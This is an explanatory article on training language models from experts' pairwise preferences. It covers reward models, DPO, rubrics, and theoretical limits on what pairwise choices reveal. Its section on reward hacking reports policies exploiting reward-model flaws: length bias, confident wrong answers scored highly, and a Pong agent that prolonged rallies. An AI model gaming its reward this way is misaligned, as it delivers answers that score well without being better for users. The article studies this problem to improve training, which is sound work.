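# Training language models on experts' pairwise preferences: where they can replace rubrics, and what other data is needed

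## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but doesn't teach it to write the letter a lawyer would send or the note a physician would sign. Developers work on that in a later stage called post-training, where one of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers that the model wrote, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

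The basic unit of data is a pairwise preference, a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, with no score attached. Anyone can make such a judgment, but developers pay experts (people with professional training or practice in the task's field) to do it when they suspect that lay readers can't tell, for example, a sound contract clause from one that only looks sound. The main alternative is for experts to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and have a model check answers against it. Most of the research on expert preferences is about whether experts' choices contain information that rubrics leave out.

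RLHF began outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) then applied the method to text, with labelers picking the best of four responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labelers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to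 those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The labelers in these projects were mostly contractors with no professional training in the subjects they judged. Anthropic's researchers also used crowdworkers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". They therefore chose tasks as familiar to ordinary people as they could find, although much professional judgment also fits that description. The mathematics is the same whether an expert or a crowdworker makes the choice.

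### Recording the choice

Suppose a supplier has missed a delivery, and the contract gives it 30 days to fix the problem. The prompt asks for a letter to the supplier on the customer's behalf. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy because it is a rule for producing answers, writes two letters. They differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A commercial lawyer reads both, without knowing which version of the model wrote each one, and picks letter A.

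Developers vary this procedure a good deal. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the model. The developers ran the variants at different levels of randomness so that the answers would differ. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the labeler reads the prompt only once. This would save a lot of time for an expert who spends most of an hour understanding a case file. The 36 pairs overlap heavily, though, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset as if they were separate judgments, their reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

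Most interfaces record more than which answer the rater chose. *Llama 2*'s annotators also marked how much better the chosen answer was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Bai and colleagues also asked how strong each preference was, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and counted the remaining comparisons equally. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the two common designs: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces the rater to pick a side. Developers commonly reduce such grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

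Preference datasets handle ties too crudely. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as "equally good" or "unable to compare". They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare. Bai and colleagues included no ties. The distinction has some meaning in professional work, since two briefs may be equally good, or may be good at such different things that a careful lawyer declines to rank them. If raters have neither option, the dataset records both cases in the same way as a firm choice.

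Reasons for the choice are even rarer. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no flags for problems such as invented information or harmful advice, but they trained the reward model on the rankings alone. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists written critiques among the richer kinds of feedback that developers seldom use extensively, because they are harder to collect. So if the lawyer rejected letter B because it would antagonize a supplier the client still needs, the reward model receives only the prompt, the two letters and the fact that the lawyer chose A, without the reason.

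### From choices to numbers

To learn from such records, the reward model needs a rule that connects the numbers it gives to the choices people make. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

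where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

Say the reward model currently gives letter A a reward of 1.2 and letter B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a lawyer drawn from the same pool will prefer A 69% of the time. Training compares this prediction with what the lawyer did. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

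loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over all the comparisons. The lawyer chose A, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had she chosen B, it would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. Either way, training changes the reward model's parameters a little to reduce the loss. After the choice of A it widens the gap between the two rewards. After a choice of B it would narrow the gap, with a push more than twice as strong, because the prediction was further from the outcome.

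The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it starts with whatever the language model has learned about contracts. It still needs many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 for Reddit summaries, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million for *Llama 2*. In the summarization experiments, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, which is discouraging if every comparison takes an expert's time.

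The 69% can be taken fairly literally for answers like those the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the gaps between scores very closely matched how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring answer. They also found that accuracy fell when both answers in a pair scored highly. Meta's helpfulness reward model was similarly weak on close calls. It picked the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the annotator had marked it "significantly better", but only 55% of the time, barely above chance, when the mark was "negligibly better / unsure". Some of this drop comes from inconsistency among annotators, who also agree less on close pairs. But developers would presumably most want an expert's judgment on close pairs of good answers.

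Meta's developers tried to recover some of the lost information by including the strength of each preference in the loss. They subtracted a margin from the difference in rewards, with a larger margin for stronger preferences, so that the reward model had to put the rewards of clearly unequal answers further apart. With an illustrative margin of 1, the loss on the pair of letters would rise from 0.37 to 0.80, even though the model already ranks them correctly. They found that this improved accuracy, mostly on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

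Only the difference between rewards matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the lawyer's choice as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The rewards have no fixed zero point, so we can't tell from them whether letter A is excellent or both letters are bad and A is slightly better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Theorists have proved more precise results about what choices alone can't reveal.

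### From numbers to a changed policy

The developers now have a reward for any letter the policy might write, including letters no lawyer has seen. The obvious next step is to change the policy so that its average reward goes up. Done without restraint this works badly, because the reward model is only accurate for answers resembling those it learned from. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀:

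maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer that the new policy π writes to prompt x. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

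This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) cancels when comparing two answers. The two letters' rewards differ by 0.8, so with β = 0.5 the odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(0.8/0.5), or about 5. If the starting policy was equally likely to write either letter, the new one is about five times as likely to write A as B. If the starting policy was ten times as likely to write B, the new one still writes B about twice as often as A. Training on preferences reweights what the model could already do, so an answer the starting policy would practically never write needs a very large reward to become common. A smaller β makes the reweighting much stronger. At β = 0.1, the same gap in reward multiplies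 the odds by about 3,000.

Nobody can apply this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approach the solution gradually with a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then makes the words of that answer slightly more probable if the score was better than expected, and slightly less probable if it was worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token (a word or a piece of one). Meta also used a simpler method, rejection sampling, which draws many answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains the policy to imitate it.

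The formula describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach in practice. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, after rescaling the rewards. Values that low would permit extreme reweighting at the optimum, but Meta stopped training before then, after 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts to decide when. Stopping early probably restrained the policy as much as the penalty did.

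*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the policy itself: −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))). Training raises the probability of the letter the lawyer chose, relative to where it started, and lowers that of the letter she rejected. If letter A has become twice as likely as at the start and letter B half as likely, then with β = 0.5 the policy's implied prediction is that lawyers prefer A two times in three. The pairs that this implied reward ranks wrongly get the most weight, and Rafailov and colleagues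 found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much simpler to run than PPO, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs, and the policy writes no new answers to be judged during training.

### Reward hacking, and why pairs go stale

A policy's measured reward can rise without any improvement in the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward over-optimization. It happens without intent, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that the reward model overrates.

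Stiennon and colleagues showed this effect directly by training policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asking labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. Part of the problem in such models is a bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. A policy trained against that model can therefore be rewarded for adding length that doesn't improve the summary.

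Other errors are more relevant to the use of experts. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance. The other was confident and well organized but gave the wrong number of electors, and the models scored it far higher. The researchers had written both answers, so the models may have failed because the text was unlike anything in their training data. But Bai and colleagues also hadn't expected their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. A rater who knows the subject could at least label such a pair correctly.

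The usual remedy for reward hacking is to collect new comparisons during training, because the policy changes and starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the problem to the first comparisons, which come from the initial model. That model's answers mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model is poorly calibrated for the high-reward answers that training pushes the policy toward. Christiano and colleagues saw an example of this in the game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

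So developers repeat the loop. The latest policy writes new pairs, people judge them, the reward model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the policy trains again. Meta gathered comparisons in weekly batches and collected new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning. Bai and colleagues also worked on a roughly weekly cycle, and found that later policies supplied the very good answers their earlier data lacked. Researchers call such data "on-policy", though Lambert notes that the term is used loosely in this field and usually means pairs from the current family of models. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF Workflow* that repeated collection is widely reported to beat training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. They couldn't afford human raters, so they used a preference model instead.

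Anyone buying expert judgment has to keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes. A lawyer's comparison of two letters from last year's model still carries information about what lawyers like, and Meta kept older public datasets in its mix without seeing any harm. But the old comparison is less useful for predicting which of two letters from the current model a lawyer would prefer, because both may avoid every mistake that decided the earlier choice.

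### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric moves the expert's work to before the model has written anything. It is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which someone or something scores a single answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the data company Scale AI, use one rubric per prompt. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ and a check cⱼ(x, y), which equals 1 if answer y meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

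r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

In training, an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a human grader) makes the checks. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrase pitfalls as things to avoid, so that meeting one always adds to the score. An invented rubric for the supplier letter, using those weights, might look like this:

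| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the supplier the 30 days that the contract allows | 1.0 (Essential) | 1 | 1 |
| Reserves the client's right to damages | 0.7 (Important) | 1 | 0 |
| States the delivery date that the supplier missed | 0.3 (Optional) | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids ending the contract before the 30 days are up | 0.9 (Pitfall) | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric reward | 2.9 in total | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 |

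The lawyer chose A, and A also scores higher on the rubric. Unlike her choice, the rubric shows why. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes pairwise data in general because a comparison combines every criterion into one verdict and hides which parts of an answer were right or wrong.

If letter B gains a sentence reserving the right to damages, its reward rises to 1.0 and it beats letter A. The lawyer may still prefer A, because B reads like the opening of a lawsuit and the client wants its parts delivered. She could add a criterion about tone, but she might then notice something else the rubric misses. It would take evidence beyond this example to show whether experts run out of criteria to add after a few rounds or have some standards they can't put into words.

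Each prompt needs its own rubric, which someone has to write. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write theirs from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria each, because rubrics by human experts were scarce. Their training drew 16 answers per prompt, so judging every criterion separately takes between 112 and 320 checks per prompt, where a reward model would need 16 scores. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which takes less computation but loses some transparency. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts rubric rewards into the same KL-penalized objective, so the policy update is the same except for the scale of the rewards. A rubric reward lies between 0 and 1, and the gap of 0.14 between the two letters would, at β = 0.5, raise the odds of A by only about a third.

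Some tasks require neither experts' choices nor their criteria during training. They can use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that a program must pass. The reward is typically 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues treat it as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but it requires somebody to define the right answer in advance. There is no such check for whether a letter will keep a supplier cooperative.

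| Source of reward | What people supply | What computes the reward | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | Many choices between answers, preferably from the current policy | A reward model | Experts can recognize the better answer, even if they can't say why |
| Rubric | Criteria and weights, usually for each prompt | An LLM judge and a weighted average | Experts can state most of what matters, and a model can check it |
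| Verifiable reward | A known answer or a test | A program | A correct answer exists and a program can recognize it |

A single task can use more than one of these. For the supplier letter, a program could check that the stated deadline falls 30 days after the notice, and an LLM judge could check that the letter reserves the right to claim damages. The lawyer could then compare only letters that pass both checks.

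## Theory: what pairwise choices can and cannot tell a learner

Developers ask the lawyer to choose between letters rather than mark each out of ten, partly because people are thought to compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to an observation the psychologist Louis Thurstone made in 1927. For example, the lawyer might give letter A a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday, yet prefer it to letter B on both days.

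Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* explains how to turn choices into distances on a scale. It does not show that people choose better than they rate. Thurstone assumed that a specimen of handwriting looks a little better on some occasions than on others. When two specimens are close in quality, these impressions overlap, and a judge sometimes picks the one that usually looks worse. The share of choices going each way therefore indicates how far apart the two specimens are. In the simplest version of the law, impressions of every specimen vary by the same amount. If judges then prefer one specimen 84% of the time, it lies about 1.4 units above the other, where a unit is the standard deviation of the impressions. The Bradley-Terry model also converts choices into distances, but with a slightly different curve.

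Comparison appealed to Thurstone because people can record a choice between two items without a measuring scale. As he noted in *Psychophysical Analysis*, they cannot record an impression of quality directly.

Researchers in educational measurement later took up the method under the name comparative judgment. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that its advocates rarely support the claim that people compare better than they rate with anything beyond Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming argued that every judgment is a comparison, but added that such judgments are "little better than ordinal". Thurstone's judges could also take in each specimen almost at a glance. Someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may instead judge each against a private standard.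 The same could happen to a lawyer comparing two forty-page contracts.

### When comparing beats scoring

Better evidence comes from computer science. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some participants, chosen at random, answered every question with a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

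| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
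| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks "error" is the rate at which participants disagreed with each other.

Comparing did better on all seven tasks. If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, choices derived from their scores should have been at least as good as choices collected directly, because processing data can't add information to it (a theorem called the data processing inequality). Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare items in some other way, which is less noisy.

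The advantage varies a lot between tasks. It is largest for distances between cities, where few people can estimate the distance well but many can say which pair is further apart. For taglines, the task closest to judging professional writing, it is two percentage points. In the spelling task, which resembles checking a document for errors, participants who compared finished in about a quarter of the time but were wrong 40% of the time, not far from guessing. Part of the time saved may come from the format, since a pair of questions needs one answer instead of two. None of the participants had special training.

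A choice still contains only one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 contains several. To find out when lower noise makes up for this, Shah and colleagues compared the best achievable error under each format. Suppose people make n judgments about d items. Scores have noise with standard deviation σ_c, and comparisons have noise with standard deviation σ_o. With scoring, the expected squared error per item is

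d·σ_c² / n

With comparing, it is

C·d·σ_o² / n

where C depends on how spread out the items are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows and rise at the same rate with d. The follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), draws the consequence that the choice of format depends on the noise levels and the range of quality, and doesn't depend on how many items or judgments there are. So if comparing is the worse format for some task, collecting ten times as many comparisons won't make it the better one at equal numbers.

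The theorem only bounds C, so it doesn't locate the crossover precisely. Even in the most favorable case, the upper bound on C is 80, which guarantees that comparing is better only when the standard deviation of scores is about nine times that of comparisons. The true threshold is probably much lower. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This is sensible for circles but harder to do for letters to suppliers, which rarely have known answers.

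These results apply to placing a single set of items on one scale, with enough comparisons to link them all. A language model, however, has to answer thousands of unrelated prompts, and raters compare only answers to the same prompt. Two papers from 2025 prove that this difference causes problems.

### A typo and a medical error

A dataset of pairwise choices records which response won each comparison, but not by how much. Suppose two versions of a model differ on three prompts. On one, version A gives correct medical advice and version B makes a dangerous mistake. On the other two, version B has better spelling and a nicer style. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) assigns illustrative values of 100 to the medical correction and 0.2 to each cosmetic one. Version B wins two of the three comparisons, but version A is better overall, by 100 to 0.4.

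They prove that if an algorithm learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better, it can't output the most preferred attainable model for every set of attainable models and every preference a developer might have.

To prove this, suppose training can reach only two models, which differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one wants the first model and the other wants the second. Their raters produce the same dataset, so the algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one developer gets the wrong model. This is true for a dataset of any size, so collecting more of the same data does not help.

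Training can sometimes improve both prompts, but the KL penalty and the finite size of the network limit how far the policy can move, so gains on some prompts come with losses on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs. The average loss fell as it should, but on 27% of the prompts it was higher than at the start. The training data did not show which of these trade-offs were worth making.

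Another of their theorems helps to show what the choices leave out. Adding a constant to the rewards of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which model is best, so the rewards' missing zero point is harmless here. But multiplying the rewards on one prompt by ten, and leaving the others alone, can change which model is best. Choices between answers to the same prompt don't determine that multiplier, so a learner can't tell from them how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a gain on another.

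Reward models do output the size of the gap between two texts, such as 0.8 for the two supplier letters or perhaps 3 for a different pair. This size is calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a large gap when raters nearly always choose the same way. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this measures the wrong thing, because a choice can be very predictable without being important. Practically everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and practically everyone who knows the subject prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same in both cases, so the inferred gaps are too. Most datasets also contain just one comparison of any given pair, which leaves no frequency to observe. A reward model can partly get around that by pooling similar pairs, but it then still learns how predictable the choice is rather than how important it is.

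Thurstone had already described a version of this problem in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. In his example, three specimens of handwriting differ in how hard they are to judge. Judges would notice the difference between each pair of neighboring specimens 71% of the time, although one gap was 1.5 times as large as the other. Equal frequencies imply equal gaps only if all the specimens are equally ambiguous, and he thought that unlikely for English compositions.

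### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters for the size of the improvement. They borrow a method from economics called willingness to pay: after choosing an answer, the rater states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Money has the useful property that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas the top mark on a five-point scale doesn't mean five times as good as the bottom one. The reward model then learns to make its reward gaps match the stated amounts. If w is the amount for moving from answer y to answer y′, the loss on that pair is

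(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

With enough data, and assuming that people value money linearly, they prove that maximizing this reward always finds the most preferred attainable model.

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers earning about $15 an hour, gave more than 25,000 such judgments on everyday chatbot conversations. They never paid the amounts they named, and they said that naming one made each comparison take roughly 6% to 10% longer. One labeler valued a full explanation of data structures at 6.34 over an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message. A more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum found that the amounts clustered more tightly, with thinner tails, than in the distribution they derive from Bradley-Terry.

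A model trained on the amounts predicted them on held-out pairs with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison favors the first model, which was trained to predict amounts. The result still shows that the amounts contain more than noise, because no model can learn to predict pure noise on new examples.

The cleanest test of whether the extra information leads to better models used only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which of two whole models they preferred. DPO favored the model they preferred overall in 83% of 401 cases when given their choices on the individual prompts, and in 90% when given the amounts. The 83% suggests that the word "impossibility" overstates how often choices alone fail. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to the preferred model 92% of the time, against 33% for choices.

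A second experiment used an existing reward model as the ground truth and generated the labels from it. Training on the exact reward gaps raised the average reward 50% more than training only on which response had the higher reward. This is roughly a best case, since no human gives such exact labels.

Finally, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the real human data.

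| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 33.3% | 33.7% |
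| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| AGIEval (standardized exams) | 30.5% | 30.6% |

The results match the theory's prediction. The model trained on amounts gets about as many pairs right as the other model, but more of the ones that matter, and its answers are somewhat less polished. It shows no more knowledge than the other model in the last three rows. The evidence is fragile, though. When the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty, the share of the new method's answers that were preferred ranged from 34% to 65%, and they report significance tests only for the three-prompt experiment. Both models also lose more than nine out of ten Arena-Hard contests. I think the result is promising but preliminary.

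### A strategy that never comes first

Whitfill and Slocum's problem arises because some prompts matter more than others. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that choices can mislead even when every prompt matters equally and the judge never makes a mistake.

They picture a trained language model as a collection of strategies for answering, which it acquired while learning to predict text. Further training only changes which strategy the model applies to which prompt. The model can't always tell in advance which strategy a prompt needs, so it must often use one strategy for a group of prompts that look alike to it.

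Their smallest example has three strategies and three queries that the model can't tell apart. They state it with general parameters, and one choice of values gives these numbers:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column gives two points for coming first on a query, one for second and none for last. This voting rule is called the Borda count, and earlier theoretical work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to it. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points and C gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so RLHF favors A. But C is worth far more in total, because it is nearly as good as the winner on every query, while A fails completely on the third.

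A better algorithm wouldn't solve this. If C's value were 0.1 instead of 0.9 on every query, all three rankings would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the best strategy. An algorithm given only the rankings must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

Under the general theorem, for any starting model and any training algorithm, some set of values makes the trained model worse than the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Going from 25 strategies to 100 doubles this lower bound. The bound holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited noiseless comparisons of any pairs during training, so the fresh comparisons that help with reward hacking don't help here.

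Zhao and colleagues think the damage is greatest for reasoning. Models that reason well often backtrack, meaning that they stop partway, reconsider an earlier step and try another route. In the answers of one such model, DeepSeek R1, the great majority of backtracking served no purpose. Backtracking is a strategy like C because it makes every answer somewhat longer and less clear but helps on the few problems where the first attempt was wrong.

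To see how raters treat backtracking, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both when given standard labeling instructions and when asked only to pick the better response.

The judge's preference is reasonable, because the shorter of two correct answers is usually better. But adding up such verdicts can favor the strategy that solves fewer problems. Suppose a direct strategy solves 70 problems out of 100, and a backtracking strategy solves those 70 and 25 more. A judge who prefers the direct answer whenever both are right will choose it 70 times and the backtracking answer 25 times. The experiment covered only pairs in which both answers were correct, and used a model as the judge,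 so it doesn't show how often this happens in real preference data.

A program can check answers in mathematics, but professional work often has no such check. A physician's note that rules out a rare but dangerous diagnosis is longer and less confident than one that goes straight to the likely cause, and for most patients the extra paragraph turns out to be unnecessary. A legal memo that double-checks every citation has the same problem. Experts who compare such documents one case at a time could gradually train a model to be less cautious, even if they judge almost every case correctly.

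### How much depends on the assumptions

Both theorems are worst-case results, so they show that bad situations exist but not how common they are in law or medicine. The 83% success rate in Whitfill and Slocum's small experiment suggests that choices often lead a learner to the right conclusion.

The loss also depends heavily on the assumption that the model can't tell prompts apart. If the model in the three-query example could recognize the third query, it would use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3. That beats C, and rankings alone are enough to find this combination. So the loss should shrink as models get better at recognizing what a prompt needs. Zhao and colleagues' other assumption, that training only redirects existing strategies, seems less important, because even if training also created new strategies, the rankings still wouldn't show how much better one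 strategy is than another.

A more serious reply is that people choose inconsistently, and if they do so more often when they value two answers almost equally, the rate of inconsistency reveals how much more they value one than the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) confirms that a learner could recover one person's values up to a constant if those values were fixed, the person judged the same pairs many times, and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

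In practice, comparisons come from many people who value different things, and each person judges few pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that some loss of average satisfaction is then unavoidable. If people are consistent enough to choose the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, the best attainable average satisfaction can be about 2.3 times what any method achieves from one comparison per person. They also found that RLHF can do exponentially worse than this as choices become more consistent.

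Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, have since partly rebutted that last finding in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyze a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting policy writes. Without the mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best any method can do. This is a theoretical argument for collecting comparisons on the current model's own answers, which developers already do for practical reasons.

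Zhao and colleagues doubt that a learner can rely on noise, because it would have to know exactly how inconsistency relates to the size of the gap, and nobody can check this directly. They also prove that a small change in the assumed relation brings the problem back. If the probability of choosing A over B is A's value divided by the sum of the two values, answers worth 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same two-to-one split as answers worth 0.08 and 0.04. A learner then can't tell from the choices that the first prompt matters ten times as much. Under this rule, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies, which is faster than its square root.

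Real comparisons may not come from a hidden score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what the Bradley-Terry model learns when they don't. It finds that learning is faster when preferences are clear and when the comparisons connect many different answers. Close calls between two good answers are therefore the slowest to learn from, even though expert judgment seems most valuable there.

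The easiest assumption to drop is that raters don't report how strongly they prefer an answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the three-query example, C would then tie for first place every time. If tied strategies split the points, C gets 4.5, A gets 3 and B gets 1.5, so C, the right strategy, wins. Zhao and colleagues warn that this works only where a coarse notion of success is good enough.

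Their preferred fix is to add a few numerical judgments, such as flags on especially poor answers. They cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a fixed factor regardless of the number of strategies. The number of numerical judgments it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They leave open how to collect such judgments from real raters.

Many developers record graded preferences but then discard the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that keeping ties and labels such as "slightly better" helps a reward model generalize from limited data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns from the data how much each grade should count, whereas Meta had set its margins by hand. The learned method matched or beat the hand-set ones on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. Grades don't provide the exchange rate that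 Whitfill and Slocum want, because a rater can use "significantly better" for both avoiding a lost lawsuit and fixing a clumsy opening paragraph, but they would still separate most typos from most medical errors.

### Why better judges don't repair the format

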